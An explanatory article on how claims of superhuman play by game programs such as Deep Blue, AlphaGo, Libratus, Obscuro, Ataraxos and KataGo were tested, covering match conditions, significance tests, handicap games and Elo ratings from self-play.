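# How superhuman play in chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy was tested, and what carries over to business, policy and war

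## What "superhuman" means in a game and what a test of it needs

Since the 1990s, computer programs have overtaken the best human players in several strategy games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and two programs from Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus and Pluribus, beat professional poker players in 2017 and 2019. Very few people can follow the programs' play, but hardly anyone now disputes the results. People accept them because of how the developers tested the programs. Those tests depended on features that games have and many other decisions lack, which matters because researchers were interested in more than games. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), which presented Libratus, gave business strategy, finance and military applications among the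 reasons for studying a game with hidden cards.

### Chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy

Chess has two players, who both see the whole board, and involves no chance. In a typical position, a player has about 35 possible moves, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs. A player wins by trapping the opponent's king, and a game can also end in a draw.

Go also has two players, no hidden information and no chance. The players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical turn has around 250 possible moves. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it, and it can influence play until the end of the game, which makes a half-finished position hard to evaluate.

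Poker adds hidden information and luck. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the form Libratus and Pluribus played, each player holds private cards, combines them with cards everyone can see, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Strong players have to bluff, but not so often that opponents can count on it.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for "supply centres" on a map. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Their promises are not binding. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a game can end when one player takes a majority of the centres, when the surviving players agree to a draw, or when it reaches the turn limit, in which case players are scored by the number of centres they hold.

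All four games are closed, meaning that the rules, legal moves and final scoring are fixed in advance. Chess, Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. In Diplomacy, two players can both gain by working together, at least for a while.

### Three claims under one word

Superhuman play is stronger than that of the best human players at a stated task under stated conditions. The task has to be stated because a small change can turn it into a different task. For example, a program beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but they played a simplified version without the bidding, according to the French technology site Clubic (2026).

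The comparison with the *best* players needs just as much care, because the term "superhuman" is used loosely. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) applies it to any performance above "strong practical baselines or human-level play", which is a much lower bar. Research on Atari video games shows how far the lower bar can mislead. Researchers used to score programs on a scale where 100 per cent stood for a human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400 per cent. Rainbow, a leading program, had a median of about 200 per cent, which was twice the human baseline but far below the records.

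Even with the reference fixed, people use the word for three different claims.

The most modest claim is that a program beat the best human in a match. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of its chess computer, claims that the machine was the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion under standard tournament time controls. It won 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If the players had been equally strong, each would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three decisive games, so the score is rather weak evidence of who was stronger. IBM retired the machine after the match.

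A bigger claim is that the program beats every human on average over a long series of games. Such a program can still lose, sometimes often. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a program for an online strategy game that beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first opponent won more than a quarter of the games, but the program was still plainly the better player. Nobody can test a program against every human, so testers use the strongest players they can find and then, ideally, a wider group. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test for Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Ataraxos won a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated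 player in the game's history, and then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

The strongest claim is that the program is unbeatable, meaning that no opponent, human or machine, can expect to beat it on average. The Pluribus paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), explains this using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game where neither side has a built-in advantage, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but can still lose single games. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. A player who does this cannot lose on average but cannot win on average either, and so does no better than anyone else. Being unbeatable therefore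 does not imply being superhuman.

A program can also beat top humans and still have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top humans, but that the humans learned to beat the programs as they gained experience. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats a superhuman Go program in most games but loses to human amateurs.

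With three or more players, the equilibrium guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each work out their own will probably not end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, they therefore replaced the theoretical target with an empirical one, which was to build a program that consistently defeats human opponents, including elite professionals. Even that may not be an adequate definition when the players' interests partly coincide. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean outside zero-sum games.

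Of the three, the claim about averages fits the definition best. A single match is evidence for it, but being unbeatable is a separate property that needs its own tests.

### Six conditions that made a test possible

Nobody can change the rules of a closed game halfway through. Plaat points out that the rules define both the possible actions and the end of the game, whereas the goals of an activity such as preparing a meal are often implicit. Fixed rules mean that both sides attempt the same task and that a later challenger can attempt it too. They also limit a proof of superhuman play to that task, so Sokota and colleagues had to run separate matches for Barrage, a variant of Stratego with 8 pieces a side.

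A finished game also has an unambiguous result, such as a checkmate, a count of territory or a pile of chips, so deciding who won doesn't depend on opinion. Brown and Sandholm observe that a game with only two players rules out collusion and has no weak third player whose mistakes could make a mediocre player look strong. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) makes the broader point that zero-sum games have a clear notion of winning, while most social interactions mix common and conflicting interests and have no such simple measure.

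Fast games let testers collect more evidence. If one game lasted ten years, the other conditions would be of little practical use. Libratus and its opponents played 120,000 hands of poker in 20 days. Go is slower, and AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol took a week in March 2016. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) gives the final result as 4–1.

Playing many games helps only if the games are comparable, which they are when they all start the same way. Every chess game begins from the same position, and every normal game of Go begins from an empty board. In the version of two-player poker that Libratus played, both sides start each hand with $20,000 in chips, whatever happened in the hand before. The results can then be averaged, and luck matters less as the number of games grows. Ataraxos, for example, played a series against Niemeijer and finished with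 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. If two equal players played 16 games with no draws, the chance that a particular one of them would win at least 15 is about 1 in 3,900. That figure treats the games as independent, but Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that they were not, because Niemeijer could adapt from game to game and the program could not. If anything, this gave Niemeijer an advantage.

A test also needs strong human opponents who are willing to play, because they set the level that the program has to exceed. Their experience in the specific game matters as well as their general standing. According to Brown and Sandholm, the rival poker program DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game, whereas Libratus faced four who did. The opponents also have to try hard, so organisers usually pay them for good results as well as for attendance.

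The last condition is a simulator identical to the real task. The rules of a closed game define its entire environment, so a simulator that implements them correctly is equivalent to the game. A game-playing program can practise and be tested there without losing performance when it moves to the real board. Developers still have to check that the simulator is correct. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games from the public server in their simulator, and its board matched the game's own software on every cell at every turn. The simulator runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one graphics processor.

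A match alone could in principle show that a program is superhuman, even if the program had no simulator. A simulator adds evidence from far more games than any human could play, and it provides the practice that made these programs strong. But it copies only the rules, not how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program trained by self-play (playing copies of itself) was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because it had learned a way of playing that conflicted with what human allies expect.

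### Why a weaker player can judge a stronger one

People can certify a player whose moves they do not understand, because they do not have to judge the moves. A verifier is any procedure that distinguishes good performance from bad without relying on the performer's word, and checking the final result of a closed game takes unusually little effort. An arbiter who would lose to Kasparov in 25 moves can still recognise a checkmate, note a resignation and add up the points, because these tasks require knowledge of the rules but very little of the skill that produced the result.

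The 1997 chess match shows the value of a score that doesn't depend on expert judgment, because the experts around it were often wrong. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most of them expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. In the fifth game, the commentators and several grandmasters thought he would win, but Deep Blue held the draw. Kasparov resigned the second game, and chess players on the Internet then discovered that he could have forced a draw from the final position, which both he and Deep Blue had missed. Neither the wrong predictions nor the later discovery changed the score.

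Experts grading the moves for quality might well have reached a different verdict. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists moves that expert players found surprising and counterintuitive, including AlphaGo's move 37 and Libratus's oversized bets. A weaker player can mistake a stronger player's unusual move for an error, but the results over enough games distinguish the two.

The result of a game doesn't show whether any single decision was good. Deep Blue received a full point for a game in which its own error had allowed a draw. To grade individual moves reliably, a judge needs to know the best move in each position, and so must be at least as strong as the player. Such judges exist for a few small games, including Connect Four. Kong and colleagues used a perfect Connect Four solver to check a program that had learned by the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that starts with only the rules.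 The program played strongly and agreed with the solver on 78.5 per cent of its moves, yet all 60 of the games they examined contained at least one error. Nobody has a perfect solver for the full game of chess or Go, so the case for superhuman play in those games rests on results over many games, and the quality of any one move has to be judged by analysis.

The table lists the landmark results with the claim attached to each.

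| Program | Game | Year | Opponent | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess | 1997 | Garry Kasparov, reigning world champion | First computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls | IBM |
| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | Lee Sedol, top professional | Match victory, 4–1 | British Go Association |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2017 | Four specialist professionals | Superhuman | Brown and Sandholm |
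| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 2019 | Fifteen professionals, in two formats | Superhuman | Brown and Sandholm |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | 2022 | Players in an anonymous online league | **Human-level** | Bakhtin and colleagues |

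## Running the match: opponent, conditions and number of games

Before a program and a person play a match, the organisers have to decide who the person will be, how long each side may think, what computer the program will run on, whether either side may study the other, and how many games to play. Each decision affects what can be concluded from the score. IBM, DeepMind and the university groups that followed them made different choices, and several long arguments about their results are really about those choices.

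### Whom to play

A claim of superhuman play should be tested against the best human player, and in an established game titles and rankings identify that person well enough. For their Stratego test, Sokota and colleagues chose Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships and had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports a match at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. The engine, Obscuro, played the person at the top of the leaderboard on chess.com, the main website for the game.

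Games against weaker opponents are weaker evidence of superhuman play, however many are played. Before its match with the top player, who was rated 2318, Obscuro played 117 games against people rated from 1450 to 2006. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 of these because of disconnections, opponents who quit early or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Leaving out games after the fact could let a tester drop inconvenient results, but here it makes little difference, because Obscuro would still have won 83 per cent if it had lost all 17. Zhang and Sandholm concluded from these games only that Obscuro was stronger than people of that level, and based their claim that it was superhuman on the match with the top player.

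A single opponent, even the best one, may be out of form or have a style that suits the program. Sokota and colleagues reduced this risk in Barrage, the smaller variant of Stratego, by testing their program against three of the four top-ranked players, each of whom had won two world championships. The program won all four series of 50 games, two of them against the top-ranked player.

Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Without the bonuses, a player who is losing badly might stop preparing, which would make the later games weaker evidence.

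### Time limits and hardware

Engines usually play better with more time, because they can examine more continuations. Zhang and Sandholm measured this by playing copies of Obscuro against each other, 10,000 games at a time. A copy with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4 per cent against a copy with a sixteenth. At the slow end, a copy with 16 seconds scored 52.3 per cent against a copy with 8. People also improve with more time, but not necessarily at the same rate. A program could therefore be superhuman in fast games and merely strong in slow ones, so a claim of superhuman play needs to state the time limit.

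Most testers use the time limit the human experts normally play under. For Obscuro that was three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, the most popular setting on chess.com. Slow games would have been a poor test because people seldom play Fog of War chess slowly and would have had little practice at it. Niemeijer had a reserve of 15 minutes, which ran down only when he spent more than three seconds on a move. His opponent, Ataraxos, averaged 1.26 seconds per move, less than human players typically take, so it didn't win by taking more time to think.

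The computers have varied widely. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that examined 100 million to 200 million moves a second, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*. Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol used 48 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips, while the stronger version that later beat Ke Jie used four.

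The size of the machine is irrelevant to whether any machine can beat the best human, but it affects who can repeat the test, since few people have access to a supercomputer. It matters even more when two programs play each other, because a difference in hardware may then explain the result.

### Who may study and who may adapt

Professional players prepare by studying their opponents' past games, but in 1997 Kasparov had far less to study than Deep Blue's team did. Schaeffer and Plaat recall that much was known about Kasparov's activities in the year before the match and very little about Deep Blue, which its team had improved in secret after losing to him in Philadelphia in 1996. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured and played exhibition games, but these were a limited guide to the full machine. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a database of grandmaster games among the reasons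 for Deep Blue's success. Campbell told AI Business that the team had also added a lot of chess knowledge since 1996, and that Kasparov could not use the same tricks again.

The rules also let the team modify the program between games. Kasparov was therefore playing against both the machine and the people who maintained it, who could learn from each game, as he could, and adjust the program. This was legitimate, but it makes the result harder to interpret because the program may have changed during the match.

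According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, Kasparov accused IBM after the match of creating a hostile environment and hinted that a hidden human had selected the machine's most damaging moves. Nobody has produced good evidence of a hidden human. But IBM built and ran the machine and paid for the match. A neutral observer with full access to the machine's records could easily have checked the charge.

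Later testers tended to give the human more help. Ke Jie had seen the games AlphaGo played online a few months earlier, and he opened their first game with moves copied from it (Google, *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game*, 2017). Zhang and Sandholm spread Obscuro's 20 games over two days so that its opponent could analyse the first ten overnight. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer in advance that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and they spread the series over three weeks to prevent fatigue and leave time for preparation. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

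It is reasonable to accept that handicap because people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 programs with experience. A short match against an unprepared opponent would not reveal a weakness that takes experience to exploit.

A program that never learns and always chooses the same move in the same position is especially easy to exploit. An opponent who beats it once can repeat the winning game move for move. In games with hidden information, a predictable player also reveals what it is hiding. Obscuro and Ataraxos therefore choose some of their moves at random, with probabilities that favour the better ones. This makes a successful trick harder to repeat, though a persistent opponent may still find a general weakness.

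### How many games to play

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was, by itself, weak evidence that the program was stronger. If two sides are equally strong and draws are impossible, each game is like a fair coin toss, and five games have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of results. The program wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four games in five other sequences, so its chance of winning at least four is 6/32, or about 19 per cent.

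Statisticians call this calculation an exact binomial test, and the resulting probability a p-value. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 5 per cent as significant. The 19 per cent is one-sided, because it counts only results in favour of the program. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the human, which doubles the figure to about 38 per cent. In a five-game match, only a 5–0 win for the program would have given a p-value below 5 per cent, and only on the one-sided test.

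Draws complicate the arithmetic, so the usual solution is to count only the decisive games. Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov had only three, which is why the earlier calculation gave equal players a 50 per cent chance of doing as well. The win was weaker evidence than AlphaGo's, even though the match was one game longer.

The table applies the same one-sided calculation to the main matches between programs and people.

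| Match | Program's wins–losses (draws) | Chance that one named side would do at least as well if both were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 (3) | 50% |
| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 (0) | 19% |
| AlphaGo's online games, New Year 2017 | 60–0 (0) | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| AlphaGo–Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 (0) | 12.5% |
| Obscuro–top Fog of War chess player, 2024 | 16–4 (0) | 0.6% |
| Ataraxos–Niemeijer, 2025 | 15–1 (4) | 0.03% |

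A high figure in the last column means that the match was too short to show whether one player was stronger, not that the players were equal. For a 4–1 score, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the winner's true chance of winning each game runs from 28 to 99 per cent.

The number of games needed depends on the size of the gap in strength. If a program wins 90 per cent of its decisive games, eight give it about an 80 per cent chance of a significant result on the one-sided test. For the same chance, it needs 23 games if it wins 75 per cent and more than 150 if it wins 60 per cent. Two programs can play that many overnight. To check a small improvement to Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm played 10,000 games between versions with and without it, and the better version scored 53.3 per cent. No grandmaster would play that many games, so matches against people can establish only fairly large gaps.

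Luck also affects how many games are needed. Sokota and colleagues chose 20 games for Stratego partly because good players have to take risks with hidden pieces, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. They used 50-game series for Barrage, where games are shorter and individual results are even more random.

### What settled the early cases

No one ever settled whether the Deep Blue of 1997 was stronger than Kasparov, because IBM retired it within months and nobody could play it again. It took another decade to establish that chess engines in general had overtaken people, and the matches were again short. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's world title, drew 4–4 with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, with two wins and four draws, a score that a player would match or better against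 an equal opponent 25 per cent of the time. Engines kept improving on ordinary computers after that, and the evidence that they were stronger than people came more from their accumulated results and ratings than from any one match. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) treated superhuman chess programs as an established fact.

Around New Year 2017, an improved version of the Go program AlphaGo played professionals online through accounts named Magister and Master, and it won all 60 games. Fortune (2017) reported that Ke Jie, the reigning world champion, was among the players it beat. Even a program that normally won 95 per cent of its games would have only about a 5 per cent chance of winning 60 in a row, so luck cannot explain the result. But the conditions were poor, because the games were unofficial and quick and the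 professionals had no chance to prepare for this opponent.

The match with Ke Jie in May 2017, which AlphaGo won 3–0, had the opposite strengths. It was a public event against the world's top-ranked player, who had studied the program, but it had only three games. The two results are convincing together because they have different weaknesses.

AlphaGo won the first of its three games against Ke Jie by half a point, a margin that made the game look closer than it was. AlphaGo was built to win, whatever the margin. Okun, reporting from the event for American Go players, wrote that professionals had noticed it played slowly when ahead. It could let an opponent catch up by many points without much risk of losing.

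All this evidence concerns the 2017 version, and it settled that the best Go programs had overtaken the best people. Silver and Hassabis report that a still later program, AlphaGo Zero, beat the 2016 version, which had played Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. That shows how far Go programs improved in about a year and a half, but not that the 2016 version was stronger than every human. The direct evidence for that is still mostly its 4–1 win over Lee.

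### Two better designs, and why their p-values are approximate

Obscuro beat the top Fog of War chess player 16–4, and Zhang and Sandholm report an exact binomial p-value of 0.0118. For Ataraxos's series against Niemeijer, Sokota and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00026, which matches the 1 in 3,900 worked out earlier. The two p-values can't be compared directly because Obscuro's is two-sided and Ataraxos's is one-sided. Obscuro's one-sided value is 0.0059, so if the players in each match were equally strong, a result at least as good as Obscuro's would be about 23 times as likely as one at least as good as Ataraxos's.

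Both figures assume that the games are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. Niemeijer's freedom to adapt broke that assumption. If he had found a set-up in the sixth game that Ataraxos handled badly, he would have used it again in the seventh and been more likely to win, so his wins would have come in clusters. If he had never found such a set-up, the program would have kept winning, and its wins would also have been linked, because they would all have depended on the same weakness staying undiscovered.

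Twenty linked games contain less information than twenty independent ones. Under a standard formula, n games with a correlation of r between every pair are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent games. With n = 20 and r = 0.1, that is 20 / 2.9, or about seven games. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation in either match. With r at 0.1, Obscuro's result would no longer be significant at 5 per cent, but Ataraxos's still would be.

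This makes the p-values approximate but doesn't necessarily weaken the conclusions, because the side that could adapt lost. The conclusions would be much less safe if a program learned from each game and the human had no time to prepare. They would also be less safe if the human got tired or gave up, which is why the breaks between games and the bonuses matter.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

A long match does not correct for unfair conditions. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess engines, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. If the two were equally strong, the chance of AlphaZero winning all 28 decisive games would be about 1 in 268 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the score.

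Critics objected to the conditions of the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that both engines had a fixed minute for every move, which made Stockfish's routines for deciding when to spend more time on a move useless. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish and given it too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

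A binomial test measures only how likely chance was to produce the score, so it cannot resolve complaints like these. If one engine is playing below its normal strength, more games will make the measured score more precise, but the match will still be unfair.

DeepMind answered with a different match, published in *Science* in December 2018. The match had 1,000 games, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so that Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish also had far more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a library of prepared opening moves.

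With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64 per cent in the first match to just over 57 per cent in the second. The original conditions may therefore have made the gap look too large, as critics said, although longer thinking times could also have produced more draws by themselves. The conditions did not explain the whole result. The two programs still ran on different hardware in the second match, and that difference is probably impossible to remove when programs are designed for different kinds of chip.

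### Using a handicap to measure the gap

When one side wins almost every game, the score stops showing how large the gap in strength is. A player just strong enough to win 60 games in a row and a far stronger one will both finish on 60–0. Go players traditionally solve this by giving the weaker player extra stones on the board at the start. The number of stones at which both sides win about half their games measures the gap between them.

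DeepMind used this method on its own programs. Okun reports that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol could give three stones to the 2015 version, and that the 2017 version could give three stones to the one that played Lee. David Silver, who led the project, warned that these stones might not convert directly into handicaps for people. Professionals suggested this was because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead, so a version that starts with extra stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up.

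In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source engine that many regard as the strongest available. Shin had a handicap of two extra stones at the start of each game, which The Korea Times put at an 18.5-point advantage and a 99 per cent chance of winning. He won the series 2–1, losing the first game and winning the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

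Seoul Shinmun's *역시 신공지능! 최고 성능 인공지능에 2승 거뒀다* (2026) notes that the 99 per cent came from KataGo's own calculations. It didn't mean that Shin could expect to win 99 games out of 100, because a small mistake can affect the rest of a game and people make more mistakes than engines do. Shin said beforehand that he would be in danger if the figure dropped below 98 per cent. In the first game it briefly exceeded 99 per cent before an error in one corner let KataGo take control, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

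The conditions gave Shin some help beyond the two stones. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. The organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. With more time or better hardware, it might well have been harder to beat.

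Shin had also spent months studying KataGo. His plan in the second game was to leave it less room to catch up, which makes sense only for a player who starts ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, and that a quarter of the board was settled by the end of it.

Before the match, some analysts had thought that even a six-stone handicap might not be too large. If they were right, Shin should have had very little chance with two stones. If that chance was 5 per cent per game, the probability of his winning at least two games out of three was less than 1 per cent. The result is therefore evidence against the six-stone estimate, at least for a well-prepared player under these conditions.

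The result is much weaker evidence that two stones is the right handicap. Three games are consistent with Shin having anywhere from a 9 to a 99 per cent chance of winning each game. Earlier results point to a larger gap. KataGo had dominated professionals who received two stones and had beaten some who received three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice with two stones. After the match, he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently.

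The engine's style adds another uncertainty. Shin observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A strong human who gives a handicap often has to take such risks, by setting traps that a better opponent would see through. If KataGo plays as though its opponent will make no mistakes, it may win fewer handicap games than expected from its strength in even games.

The claim that Go engines are superhuman still stands, because it is about even games. A player who needs an 18-point start to win two games out of three is the weaker player, and the handicap is an attempt to measure by how much. Shin said before the series that beating the engine in an even game was currently impossible, and afterwards that the careful defence that had protected his lead would probably not win one. To challenge the claim, a person would have to beat a leading engine regularly in even games through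 generally better play. Exploiting one specific flaw, as the attacks on KataGo did, would not be enough.

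## Elo ratings and self-play: measuring strength beyond a single match

A match compares two players under one set of conditions. Most pairs of players never meet, though, and the strongest programs now play nearly all their games against other programs. Rating systems turn many results into one number per player, which can be used to predict the score of a match that hasn't taken place. The predictions assume that games connect all the players, directly or through others, and that the players fall into a single order of strength, but both assumptions can fail when the players are programs.

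### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo devised the most widely used system for chess players. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' Elo ratings. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 for a player 200 points ahead and 0.91 for a player 400 points ahead.

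After each game, the system moves the rating towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose a player rated 1,800 meets one rated 1,600, and K is 20. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so a win adds 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points and a loss subtracts 20 × 0.76 = 15.2. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. A player whose rating is too low will score better than expected and gain points until the expected score matches the results.

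The formula also works in reverse, converting a score of E into a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)) points. A score of 80 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 241 points, and 85 per cent to about 301. AlphaGo scored 80 per cent against Lee Sedol, which puts it about 241 points above him. But they played only five games, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 160 points below Lee to about 900 above.

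The Elo formula can't convert a perfect score into a rating gap, because it would have to divide by zero, but a perfect score can still set a lower limit on the gap, though not an upper one. With 95 per cent confidence, AlphaGo's 60–0 record online supports a lead of at least about 500 points over its opponents, and AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the 2016 version of AlphaGo supports a lead of at least 600.

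### Comparing players who never met

Suppose a program scores 80 per cent against the human champion, and a newer program scores 85 per cent against the first. These scores correspond to Elo gaps of 241 and 301 points, which add up to 542, so the newer program should score about 96 per cent against the champion, whom it has never played. Developers can therefore rate a program above people without arranging a new match against a human each time they improve it.

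Elo ratings can compare programs with people only if some games link the two groups. If people played only people and programs played only programs, adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would not change any expected score within either group, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. The best program could then be far stronger or far weaker than the best person, and the results would be consistent with either.

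A few games between the pools solve this problem, but any uncertainty about their results affects every comparison between a program and a person. If the first program's 80 per cent came from five games, another 10,000 games between the two programs would do little to show how the newer one compares with the champion.

### How AlphaGo Zero used self-play

Self-play is used to train a program and to measure its progress. In training, the program learns from each game's result to favour the moves that led to wins, and the games stay challenging because the opponent improves too. To measure progress, a new version plays against older ones.

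AlphaGo Zero relied on both. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle whose parts ran in parallel:

1. The best neural network so far played 25,000 games against itself, examining 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. This took about 0.4 seconds per move.
2. A second network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. It learned to predict which moves the search had favoured and who had won.
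3. After every 1,000 training steps, a copy of this network played 400 games against the current best.
4. If the copy won more than 55 per cent of them, it replaced the current best. It then generated the next self-play games and became the opponent for later copies.

The 55 per cent threshold was meant to stop a network from being promoted by luck. If two networks are equally strong, the newer one has only about a 2 per cent chance of winning more than 220 of 400 games. But a network with a true winning rate of 55 per cent, a real improvement of 35 Elo points, would fail about half the time. This mattered little, because another copy was soon ready for testing.

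These tests showed only that each network beat the one before it. To rate the program on a scale that included people, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo at five seconds a move. They fixed the ratings of the 2015 version and three older Go programs at their published values. They also included the results of AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion, Fan Hui, because otherwise, they write, the ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

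| Version | Rating | Games against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui; result helped to set the scale |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1; result helped to set the scale |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 4,858 | Won 60–0 online and 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5,185 | None reported |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which implies a score of about 87 per cent. AlphaGo Zero won a separate 100-game match 89–11 with two hours per player, so in this case ratings from very fast games predicted the result of slow ones well.

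The comparison with people is much less precise. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives Ke Jie, the best human player at the time, a rating of about 3,700. If his rating and AlphaGo's are on the same scale, he could expect to win about one game in 5,000 against AlphaGo Zero, but only two short matches connect AlphaGo's scale to human players. The order of the players is much more certain, because AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master.

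Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human players. It predicted 54 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49 per cent for a self-trained network of the same size. Yet the self-trained player was beating the imitator within a day of starting to learn. If the developers had measured strength by agreement with experts, they would have ranked the weaker program higher.

### Why self-play ratings can be too high

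A program that trains against its predecessor may learn to beat that predecessor in particular. Suppose a new version learns to exploit one bad habit of the old version and wins 75 per cent of their games, a gap of 191 Elo points. Against an opponent without that habit, the new version might do only 35 points better than the old one did, but its gain on the self-play scale is still 191 points. If this happened at each of 20 updates, the self-play scale would show a total gain of 3,820 points, compared with 700 against the other opponent.

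Selection can add to the error. If a developer tests many new versions and keeps only those that score above 55 per cent, some will have passed by luck. Adding up the Elo gains implied by those scores would credit each version with at least 35 points, even if it was no stronger than the one it replaced.

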